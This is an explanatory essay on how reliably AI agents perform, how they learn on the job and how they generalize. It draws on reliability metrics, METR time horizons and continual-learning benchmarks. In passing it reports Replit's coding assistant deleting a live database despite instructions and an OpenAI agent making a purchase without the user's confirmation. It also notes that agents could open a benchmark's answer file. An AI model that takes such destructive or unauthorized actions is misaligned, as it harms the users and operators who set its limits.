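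The paper's preprint had a mistake here, which four readers noticed independently. It used the variance formula for estimating a whole population's spread from a small sample. This made the score negative for any task with mixed results, and the program then set it to zero, so four successes in five runs counted as no more consistent than three. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four in five and 0.04 for three in five. With only five runs, luck can still make an erratic agent look slightly more consistent than it is. An agent that really succeeds half the time would score 0.2 on average rather than 0.

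Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to check. That requires discrimination, which means the agent reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on the tasks it gets wrong. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

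The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but leaves out safety. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from one. An agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Averaging safety with the other dimensions would hide this difference even more, so they recommend treating safety as a separate requirement.

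### What the Princeton tests found

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers tested them on two benchmarks. They took 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

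Each agent tried each task five times. The researchers also reworded every request in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model checked the record for broken rules.

Accuracy rose a lot over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Princeton added four newer models for the published version, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The newer models were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA.

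Some dimensions of reliability improved more than others. Calibration improved, and newer models broke fewer rules. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Most models handled broken tools well but could still have trouble when a user wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways of solving a problem.

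Discrimination is the most worrying result for anyone hoping to do without the checker. The most accurate agent in the tracker succeeds on 80% of tasks, but its discrimination score is 0.54, which means its confidence is almost no help in identifying the 20% it gets wrong.

The lowest-ranked agent in the tracker fails five tasks out of six and still gets an overall score of 0.69, so the highest score, 0.87, doesn't mean that an agent is 87% reliable in the ordinary sense. To match a top human, an agent would also need high accuracy.

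Measuring reliability also requires a sound test. When the Princeton team audited their software, they found three ways for agents to access GAIA's answers, including a file of answers in a folder the agents could open. They also found a fault that made every task with a certain type of spreadsheet fail. They fixed these problems for the published version. Errors in a benchmark's answer key also distort the results, because an agent that is right and confident but marked wrong looks overconfident.

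The study covers only two benchmarks, and its newest models are now a generation old. Reliability might also improve on its own as accuracy rises. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would bring consistency, but argue that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. This argument weakens as AI nears the level of top humans, because an AI that matched them at routine work would make few mistakes of any kind. Even then, high accuracy on a benchmark would not guarantee robustness outside it, and a single failure could still be disastrous.

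### How small errors add up

Booking a flight might take 70 small steps, such as reading a date, choosing a fare and typing a passport number. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the booking, it succeeds with probability 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%. To book 99 flights in 100, it could make at most about one mistake in 7,000 steps.

Errors also accumulate across tasks. An agent that succeeds on 90% of bookings has only about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of getting twenty in a row right. AI researchers distinguish between pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. With a success rate of 90% and five attempts, pass@k is 99.999% and pass^k is 59%. A high pass@k is enough for a mathematician looking for one correct proof, but an airline needs a high pass^k because it has to get every booking right.

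Both calculations assume that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. People often make small mistakes, but they notice most of them. If the agent noticed and fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes, the rate of uncorrected mistakes per step would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and its success rate over 70 steps would rise from 50% to 93%. Noticing and fixing mistakes may therefore be a quicker way to become reliable than avoiding them.

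### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has the best-known measurements of how AI success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the human took. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The AI usually finishes several times faster than the person.

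OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and just over an hour at 80%.

METR corrected an error in its method that March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) then gave the 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks and that the best models now solve most of its tasks. METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

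*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the one-week figure is rough.

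A 50% success rate on week-long tasks is impressive, but few employers would accept it from a top professional. The 80% horizon is more relevant to reliability, and a 99% horizon would be better, but METR doesn't publish one. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Ord's constant failure rate

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to estimate the missing figure. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. If the 50% horizon is H, the chance of completing a task of length t is

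S(t) = 2^(−t/H).

This is the arithmetic of the 70 steps again, with minutes in place of steps. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the model gives these horizons:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 99% | About 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | About 52 seconds |

Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens the tasks an agent can handle about tenfold. An agent that succeeds at day-long tasks half the time can match the dependability people expect of a careful colleague only on tasks that take less than ten minutes.

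The data differ from this model in several ways, mostly by showing lower reliability. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, but the measured value was 25 minutes. It predicts more than four and a half hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the first estimate was about one hour.

Whether GPT-5 succeeds also depends much more on the task than on luck. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon. Over six runs of each task, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 were equally likely to fail at every task of a given length, no more than about 7% of these tasks should have had the same result in all six runs, but about two thirds did.

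Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Fithian was examining METR's curve, but the result also counts against Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate. Under that assumption, an agent that succeeds on 95% of two-minute tasks should succeed on only 46% of 30-minute ones. The result also means that if a model succeeds on about 80% of tasks at every length between two and 30 minutes, a small change in its score could move its 80% horizon from one end of that range to the other.

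A likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in kind. Some short tasks contain a step that a given AI system can't do, however many times it tries. Those tasks lower the success rate even at short lengths, which makes high-reliability horizons shorter than the model predicts.

This leaves the 99% horizon very uncertain. From the February figures for Claude Opus 4.6, Ord's model gives about 13 minutes, while extending the kind of curve METR fits gives about nine seconds. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%. If so, unreliability would delay automation but not prevent it. The delay would be about two years on Ord's model and nearly four on METR's curve if the current doubling time held.

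### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and, in the original set, results that a computer can check. Its testers start without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work that are much lower than METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with what the same models should achieve if METR's results carried over. At 80% success, the predicted horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI.

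The comparison is indirect because METR had not tested these models, so Naam inferred their horizons from another index of capability. Naam also discusses the objection that some real assignments may be impossible to complete as described. If a fifth were impossible, even a perfect worker could complete at most 80%. Still, these objections would have to explain a very large gap, and OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

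Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a more direct test by giving six models tasks from its own work. The models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead Epoch's index of capabilities. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

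METR's November update had a similar result. Faisal reports that models had to design AI evaluations METR might use in its research, and staff found none of them good enough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Both tests measure the quality of the work more than its consistency. Work that always falls short is consistent in the Princeton sense, but an employer would not call it reliable. Open-world evaluations, in which people study how an agent handles one long real task, can reveal failures that such ratings miss.

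### How reliable are people?

No published study appears to have tested top professionals and AI agents on the same repeated tasks and scored both on the Princeton metrics. In the GAIA paper, people answered about 92% of the benchmark's questions correctly, but this is an average for ordinary respondents. It doesn't show whether they would have given the same answer twice, or whether they knew when they were wrong.

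Comparing the consistency of agents and people directly would be awkward. An agent can attempt the same booking five times with no memory of the earlier attempts, but a person remembers and gets better. Researchers could give people many similar bookings instead, but the results would reflect learning as well as consistency.

METR's human testers, professionals with about five years of experience on average, come closest to a baseline. They sometimes fail too, and on some tasks none of them succeeded. METR calculates the length of a task from successful attempts only. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises AI time horizons by 28% to 47%, because it increases the estimated time each task takes a person.

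Another way to compare AI with humans is by how steeply their success rates fall as tasks get longer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* concluded that Claude 4.5's success rate already fell about as gradually as that of METR's human testers, but added that the trend was noisy. If so, longer tasks no longer reduce AI's success rate more than people's, at least on tidy software problems. But the testers were new to each project, while top professionals usually know the projects they work on.

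Safety engineers estimate human error rates with methods such as HEART, which J. C. Williams introduced in 1986 and nuclear engineers still use. HEART assigns a typical error rate to each kind of task. A trained and motivated person doing a familiar routine task, with time to correct slips, makes an error in about 0.04% of attempts. The rate is about 2% for quick routine work that needs little skill and 16% for complex work that needs real understanding. Engineers then multiply the rate to account for bad conditions, by up to 11 for a shortage of time and up to 17 for an unfamiliar situation.

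By these figures, people are extremely reliable at some tasks and quite unreliable at others, so no single number describes human reliability. The rates are also estimates for industrial work and don't describe the best people in each occupation. For booking flights, though, the difference between top and ordinary humans may hardly matter. An ordinary travel agent passes the essay's test, and the best agents probably stand out by finding better trips. Ordinary agents presumably sometimes book the wrong city, so the standard can't be zero errors, but the essay doesn't specify how rare errors should be.

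Proving that an AI is as reliable as a careful person would take far more testing than anyone does now. As a statistical rule of thumb, n attempts without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 3 in 1,000 takes about 1,000 perfect bookings, and showing that it is below 4 in 10,000 takes about 7,500. The Princeton version of τ-bench has 26 tasks with five runs each. An agent that passed all 130 runs might still fail as often as once in every 43 attempts. Current tests are too small to show that an agent is as reliable as a careful professional, though they can show that it is less reliable.

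Some machines have to be much safer than people. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. No one could confirm that rate by trial and error, so engineers analyze how each part might fail and limit the consequences. They can do this because they know the conditions an aircraft will fly in. An AI agent may encounter any website or instruction, and researchers haven't agreed on whether it has failed when it gets the right result in an unsafe way.

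### Buying reliability

A company can get reliable results from a less reliable agent by running it several times, if it has a good way to choose between the attempts. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, its attempts are independent, and a test always identifies a correct result, then allowing up to three attempts raises the success rate to 99.2%. This works well for mathematical proofs and for programs with thorough tests, where a computer can check the results.

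Repetition fails when the attempts go wrong for the same reason. GPT-5 failed about a third of the METR tasks near its horizon in every run. Even with a perfect checker and many attempts, it would still have solved only about two thirds. Voting has the same weakness. If three independent agents are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But on a question where each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than a single agent.

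Most office work also lacks a perfect checker. An agent could pass its least confident results to a person, but with discrimination close to 0.5 this saves little work. The person might review half of all the bookings and find only about half of the mistakes. Actions that can't be undone also can't be retried, and if three agents each book a flight to Paris to compare results, they buy three tickets. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

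The obvious safeguard is to ask the client to confirm the city, date and price before paying. This would catch the flight to London and takes only a few seconds. Programmers have similarly reviewed the code that AI assistants write before it takes effect, which helps explain why these imperfect tools spread so widely. But having a person approve every action limits how much work the AI can do, as in the bottleneck formula. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful as an assistant but still too unreliable to replace a person.

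Companies could have another AI check the work. People make themselves reliable in a similar way, with checklists and second signatures. In HEART, someone who has to switch a system to a new state in one attempt, without procedures or supervision, gets it wrong about 26% of the time. With a procedure and some checking, the rate falls to 0.3%. It would be unfair to compare an AI working alone with a professional who has colleagues and procedures to catch her mistakes, so a team of agents that check one another should count as one system. But human checks work partly because the second person has different habits and blind spots from the first. Copies of one model share the same training, so an error that one makes confidently may look right to the others.

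## What would it take to learn and adapt like top humans?

When the checker at the market research firm finds a mistake, she tells the analyst, and a good analyst doesn't make it again. In her first six months, a new analyst learns that one client wants prices adjusted for inflation and that a certain supplier's December figures always need correcting, neither of which was written down. When the firm changes its survey software, she drops the shortcuts that no longer work and keeps what she knows about the clients. After six months she is far more useful, though no more intelligent, than when she started.

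An AI system that learned nothing from one report to the next would continue to need its work checked, even if it made fewer mistakes than a new analyst.

### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in a June 2025 essay that current models lack this kind of learning on the job. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours or more trying to use language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, which impressed him, but it never improved, so he kept paying people to do it. His editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves, such as what the audience liked.

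Patel compares correcting a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who get one attempt each. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from those notes. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. Within a session, a model can pick up Patel's preferences. After he has rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, it starts to make good suggestions for the next paragraph, but it loses what it learned about his preferences when the session ends.

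Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared, though this figure is his judgment rather than a calculation. Two Anthropic researchers had told him that AI would automate white-collar work within five years even if progress stalled, because companies could collect data on each task. He also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does, so that after six months an AI video editor would understand his channel as well as a human editor would.

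Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that something else was holding AI back at most useful tasks. In mid-2025, agents could not match three hours of a programmer's work, so their failure to improve over six months hardly mattered. This objection is weaker now that METR's time horizons have reached about a week. But AI seems to do much worse on companies' internal work than on METR's tasks, and missing background knowledge could explain part of that gap, as Patel's argument would predict.

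### How today's systems learn

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to a text. During training, a program gives the model enormous amounts of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In later stages, the program strengthens whatever led to good answers or successful actions. The developer then normally freezes the weights and releases the model. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can use the knowledge in its weights quickly, but this knowledge is static after training and hard to update precisely. A released system can learn more in three ways.

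The first is to use its context window, the text the model can take into account at once. If a user corrects the format of a date, the correction stays in the conversation and affects the next reply, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. It works immediately and needs no training, but the model has to take the accumulated text into account at every step, so a longer history takes more computation. The window is also limited, so when a session gets long, a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code replaces the history with a summary. Patel found that it would then often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

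A system can also keep an external memory. The agent saves notes, records of past work or step-by-step procedures in files, and software copies the relevant ones into the context window for a later task. The files last until someone deletes them, and they are easy to copy to other agents. But an agent can save a false lesson. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gem-making game in which one combination of ingredients failed. The agent's software then added a rule to the agent's instructions against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. An agent can also overlook the right note or rely on an outdated one.

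The third way is further training, which changes the model's weights. The lessons then take up no room in the context window, and they can include habits that nobody could put into words. But training requires computing power and a way to tell good work from bad, and a company that wants to keep its lessons private needs its own version of the weights.

Further training can also erase old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers have known about it since 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). It arises because the same weights serve many skills. If all the new examples are about Spanish contract law, the training program changes whichever weights reduce errors on those examples. Because none of them test chemistry, the program can't detect that the model is getting worse at it. Engineers can mix old examples into the new training, or limit changes to the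 weights that matter most for old skills. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, which they can remove if something goes wrong.

### How much experience does learning take?

A learner is sample efficient if it needs little experience to reach a given level of skill. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared people and machines on simple video games whose rules the players had to work out. People had one minute on each level and solved 75% of them. A neural network trained from scratch, with 100,000 weight updates for each level, solved 28%. Networks of this kind needed orders of magnitude more experience than people to learn the games.

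The comparison favors people, because an adult trying an unfamiliar game already knows how games tend to work. Language models also start with a lot of knowledge, and with their weights frozen they learned these games in context about as fast as people did, with some help from a prompt that gave hints about discovering rules. The best model solved 65% of the levels, somewhat fewer than people did. The models were also worse at using what they learned from a win. After winning a level, people typically won it again in 32 moves, while the models took between 45 and 88. Many of the models repeated their first winning route, including its detours, though the DeepSeek models rarely did.

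So today's systems have one way of learning that is fast but lasts only as long as the text stays in the model's context, and another that lasts but seems to need far more experience. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two directly. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing one software project or correcting faulty queries to one database. The model attempted each task sixteen times, and the researchers scored these attempts before letting it learn from them, so its scores on later tasks showed whether earlier ones had helped.

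| How the model learned | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No learning | 28.8% |
| Changing a small set of added weights | 37.0% |
| Keeping past attempts in the context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Learning from experience through the context raised the model's success rate by about 21 percentage points, while learning from the same kind of experience through weight training raised it by 8. Doing both added another 2 points, little more than random variation could produce, although adding weight training helped with all four context-management methods tested.

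The 37.0% comes from reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in its better attempts. When the model was instead trained to imitate the answers it would give with hindsight, its success rate in a suite of everyday apps fell from 57.7% to 44.8%. It had trained on those same apps, so training can damage the skill it is meant to improve.

Learning through context also had a drawback. As the model got used to the database, it increasingly submitted corrections without first running a query to test them. Reinforcement learning restored much of this testing. The study used a small model, and larger ones may behave differently. It also gave the model sixteen attempts at every assignment and an automatic grade for each. Few employees or AI assistants get that much feedback, and Patel's editors had to learn from occasional remarks.

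### Measuring improvement

A high score on a series of tasks doesn't show that a system has learned anything, since it may have been good at them from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with this by running each system twice. In one run the system kept its experience from task to task, and in the other it started every task afresh. If r₁ is the average score with experience, r₀ the score without it and r_max the highest possible score, then

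gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 15 of a possible 60 points.

The benchmark covers six kinds of work, including forecasting sales, playing poker and repairing software. In one, the system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels and scores higher if it makes fewer exploratory queries. A competent analyst would work out the labels early and then need hardly any queries.

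Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with nothing more than its full history in the context window. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model, gained 19.5%, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better learner. Special memory software didn't help much. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its plain history, at about $18 a run, but 8.6% with ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, at about $63. Only one memory system, Mem0, did as well as the plain history with that model. Some systems kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

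Those models were from spring 2026. *Continual Learning Exam*, from October, tested somewhat newer models on work closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments each. In one series, the agent lists the bug fixes that affect a company's chip. It then uses the list to diagnose a fault, adapt the fixes, prepare a security review and write a notice to customers. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next.

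The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of all the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series, even with feedback and a second try after a failure. It passed 86% of the first assignments. At that rate, it would have completed about 47% of the series, so whatever it learned along the way didn't make up for the rising difficulty. The exam can't show how much it learned, because the researchers did not run the same system with its memory wiped between series. The grading was strict, since each assignment had an average of 27 requirements and the system had to meet all of them to get credit.

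Feedback seems to matter a great deal. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 8 series with one try and no feedback, and 23 with feedback and a second try. Some of that improvement may come from the extra try alone. But *SkillLearnBench* (Ribeiro, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) also found that when agents revised their saved procedures over several rounds, they improved if the feedback came from outside, but the procedures drifted if the agents relied only on their own judgment. The analyst in the market research firm, by contrast, can often tell without outside feedback that a report has gone badly.

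### When the rules change midway

An employee who learns a job well also has to notice when something they learned is no longer true. In November, *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this, using 352 tasks in 18 simulated workplaces, such as a cinema's booking office and a hospital's appointment desk. At 26 points, the researchers changed something without telling the agent and left everything else as it was. A folder might move, a tool might stop working for a certain job, or a different person might have to approve a request. Agents had a limited budget for searching and acting, so they couldn't explore everything again.

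The table gives results for three leading models. The first three columns are scores out of 100. The last column is the share of necessary corrections the agent had saved by the end of the first task that a change affected.

| Model | Without saved experience | With saved experience | First task after a change | Corrections saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6% |
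| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3% |

Saved experience roughly tripled the scores, which shows that frozen weights and good notes are enough for a lot of useful learning. By the formula from *Continual Learning Bench*, Gemini 4 Argon's gain was about 75%. That doesn't mean learning has become three times as good since the spring, because the tasks are different and the budget made starting without saved experience especially hard.

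The agents' performance fell sharply when something changed. To see why, Huang and colleagues examined 487 cases in which an agent had known the relevant facts before the change. Agents had corrected 21% of the outdated information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. They kept about 90% of what was still true throughout, so they were much more likely to leave an outdated note in place than to discard an accurate one.

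A person would not have recorded every correction after one task either, since one task may reveal only part of what has changed. The main results include no human scores, so they don't show how far agents are from a good employee. By the fourth affected task, agents had almost completely recovered from changes in where things were or how they were connected, but the benefit of experience was still about 9 points lower than before after changes in how the tools worked.

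*Δτ-Bench* (2026) focuses on that harder case, in which tools disappear or get replaced while better ones arrive. The strongest system completed 42.3% of the tasks. Methods for learning procedures gave agents an early advantage, but it didn't reliably last as the tools kept changing. Even a well-learned procedure can hurt an agent's performance when the tools it relies on are gone.

In both of these tests, the agent can learn from one task and do better on the next. But an agent may also have to change course during a task, as the travel agent does when the airline's staff go on strike. *SWE-Shift* (2026) sets up 120 such situations for coding agents. Each change has to be relevant, so that an agent that ignores it can fail, and recoverable, so that the task can still be finished. Without the second condition, an agent could be judged rigid for failing a task that nobody could have finished.

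### People and AI at the same games

*Learn2Play Bench* is one of the few tests of learning that compare AI with humans. It has 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work doesn't. Players must discover the rules by trial and error, and they play each game five or ten times. In half of the games, the characters or the layout change between rounds but the rules stay the same. Between 21 and 30 students played each game.

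| Player | Best round | Average round | Improvement from early to late rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Five best students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |

The best students reached a higher peak score than either model, but the models had better averages and improved slightly more. The human figures are also generous, because Li and colleagues chose the best student in each game afterwards, by the same peak score that the table reports, which rewards luck as well as skill. The software around a model also affects its score. Claude Opus 5, an older model, reached 81.8 when it ran in Claude Code instead of the open-source program used for the other models, so Opus 5.5 might also do better in Claude Code. On the other hand, students who volunteer for an experiment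 aren't top professionals, and some made less effort in the later rounds.

The students also tried more varied approaches than the agents, which tended to repeat what had worked. After a bad round, the top three students in each game went on to set a new personal best 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. In one run of the gem game, Claude Opus 5 concluded after several failures that more valuable gems were impossible to make, and it kept making the same kinds. The models did better at games that needed long sequences of actions or precise calculations.

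Several models learned more slowly when the characters and layouts kept changing. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points a round when the game stayed identical and by 2.2 when they changed. It kept testing each new boss's preferences, while Claude Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses. The changes made only a small difference to how fast Opus 5 learned, and Qwen 3.8 Max did not slow down.

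On these games, the best models learn about as well as the best of a few dozen students. But playing ten rounds of a text game is very different from spending six months in a job. Even all 120 series of *Continual Learning Exam*, played in a row, took Claude Opus 5 only about 59 hours.

### Does AI need a new way to learn?

Most people in this debate agree that AI will need to learn on the job. They disagree about whether longer contexts, better notes and more training would be enough, or whether researchers first have to discover something new.

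Patel doubts that text is enough, because some of what an editor knows is as hard to write down as how to play the saxophone, and a summary loses it. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he noted that AI companies were paying for special training environments to teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this would be a waste of money if models were about to learn such things for themselves, and that AGI was not close if they weren't. People don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalize "dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental.

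The argument about spending is weaker than it looks, because a company that trains a model to use Excel makes that skill available to millions of users at once, while a person who learns Excel teaches only herself. Training the model in advance might be worth the money even if every copy could have learned Excel on its own.

Greenblatt thinks human and machine learning differ only in degree. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. AI is worse at judging its own work and needs more experience for each adjustment, but it is improving at both. The 2026 results partly support him. Reinforcement learning during use worked for Mirtaheri and colleagues, though it relied on automatic grades, and Ribeiro and colleagues found that agents' own judgment was still a poor substitute for outside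 feedback.

AI also has an advantage over any employee, since developers can in principle give what one copy learns to all the others. Patel expects that once AI can really learn on the job, copies will work in every occupation and combine what they learn. He thinks such a system might in effect become a superintelligence without any further advance in its design. He offers no measurements of pooled learning to support these predictions.

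Pooling experience across copies would make up for poor sample efficiency in some kinds of work but not in others. If an AI needs a thousand times as much experience as a person to master an airline's website, a million copies using the site will gain that experience very quickly. But a client who hates early departures and books ten trips a year provides only ten bookings' worth of evidence about her tastes, however many copies are working elsewhere. Other clients' preferences may even mislead the AI about hers. Pooling also spreads false lessons as easily as true ones, and many companies won't want their rivals to benefit from what an AI learned in their offices.

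An AI would have to rely on its context and notes for such local knowledge. This looks more promising than Patel's saxophone example suggests, because an agent can keep drafts and corrections instead of a summary. Unsummarized histories did well in *Continual Learning Bench* and in the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues. In *Learn2Play Bench*, they beat four methods that were more elaborate with one model, but not with another. It is less clear whether this would work for six months of drafts, meetings and remarks in the corridor. The record might not fit in the context window, and much of what was said would never have been written down.

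The joint essay's threshold depends only on what AI can do. An AI that combined pooled training with detailed records would count as learning like a top human if, after the six months, it was as good at the job as the best human editor. It would also have to keep up when the job changed, which is where the agents in Huang and colleagues' test lost most of their advantage.

In 2025, the two sides disagreed more about the reasons for their forecasts than about the dates. One AI 2027 author replied to Patel that they had few serious disagreements besides this one. The author gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, earlier than Patel's 2032, because AI that speeds up research would also speed up the discovery of better ways to learn. Greenblatt thought that AI would probably automate AI research before it matched the best people's sample efficiency. In December 2025,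 Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that he expected companies to release early versions of continual learning within a year, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

AI 2027 also describes a gradual path, in which developers retrain a model on its recent work every week and later every day. That would need no single breakthrough, but each round of training would have to add new lessons without erasing old ones.

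## Can AI generalize to new situations, and can tests show it?

Even daily retraining can teach an AI only about work that it or its copies have already done. Suppose the market research firm has spent ten years studying food companies and has nothing in its files about satellites, and then a maker of small satellites asks it for a report. A good analyst will still produce something useful, because she knows that customers exaggerate what they would pay, and that a market with twelve buyers calls for interviews rather than a survey. An AI that generalized as well as a top human would also do well on this first report.

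Generalization is hard to test because outsiders rarely know what an AI was trained on. If it writes a good report on the satellite market, it may have reasoned from what it knew about other markets, or it may have been trained on two hundred reports about satellites.

### Skill and how fast a system acquires it

The AI researcher François Chollet tried to separate these possibilities in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. A chess program can beat every living person and still be unable to play checkers. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the new task differs from the old ones.

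Two students get the same mark in Portuguese, one after three years of lessons and the other after three months. The second seems to learn faster, but her speed is less impressive if she grew up speaking Spanish. And if the exam only repeated textbook exercises, neither mark shows how well the student would cope in Lisbon.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's tests, defines AGI similarly. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it says an AGI could "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The joint essay sets a higher standard in one respect, since it compares AI with top humans, but it doesn't mention efficiency.

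The amount of training an AI needs matters to the argument about displaced workers, though an employer may not care about it once the AI can do the job. If AI needs months of data collection and training for each new kind of work, people can do that work in the meantime. They lose that option only when AI can take up new work about as quickly as they can.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

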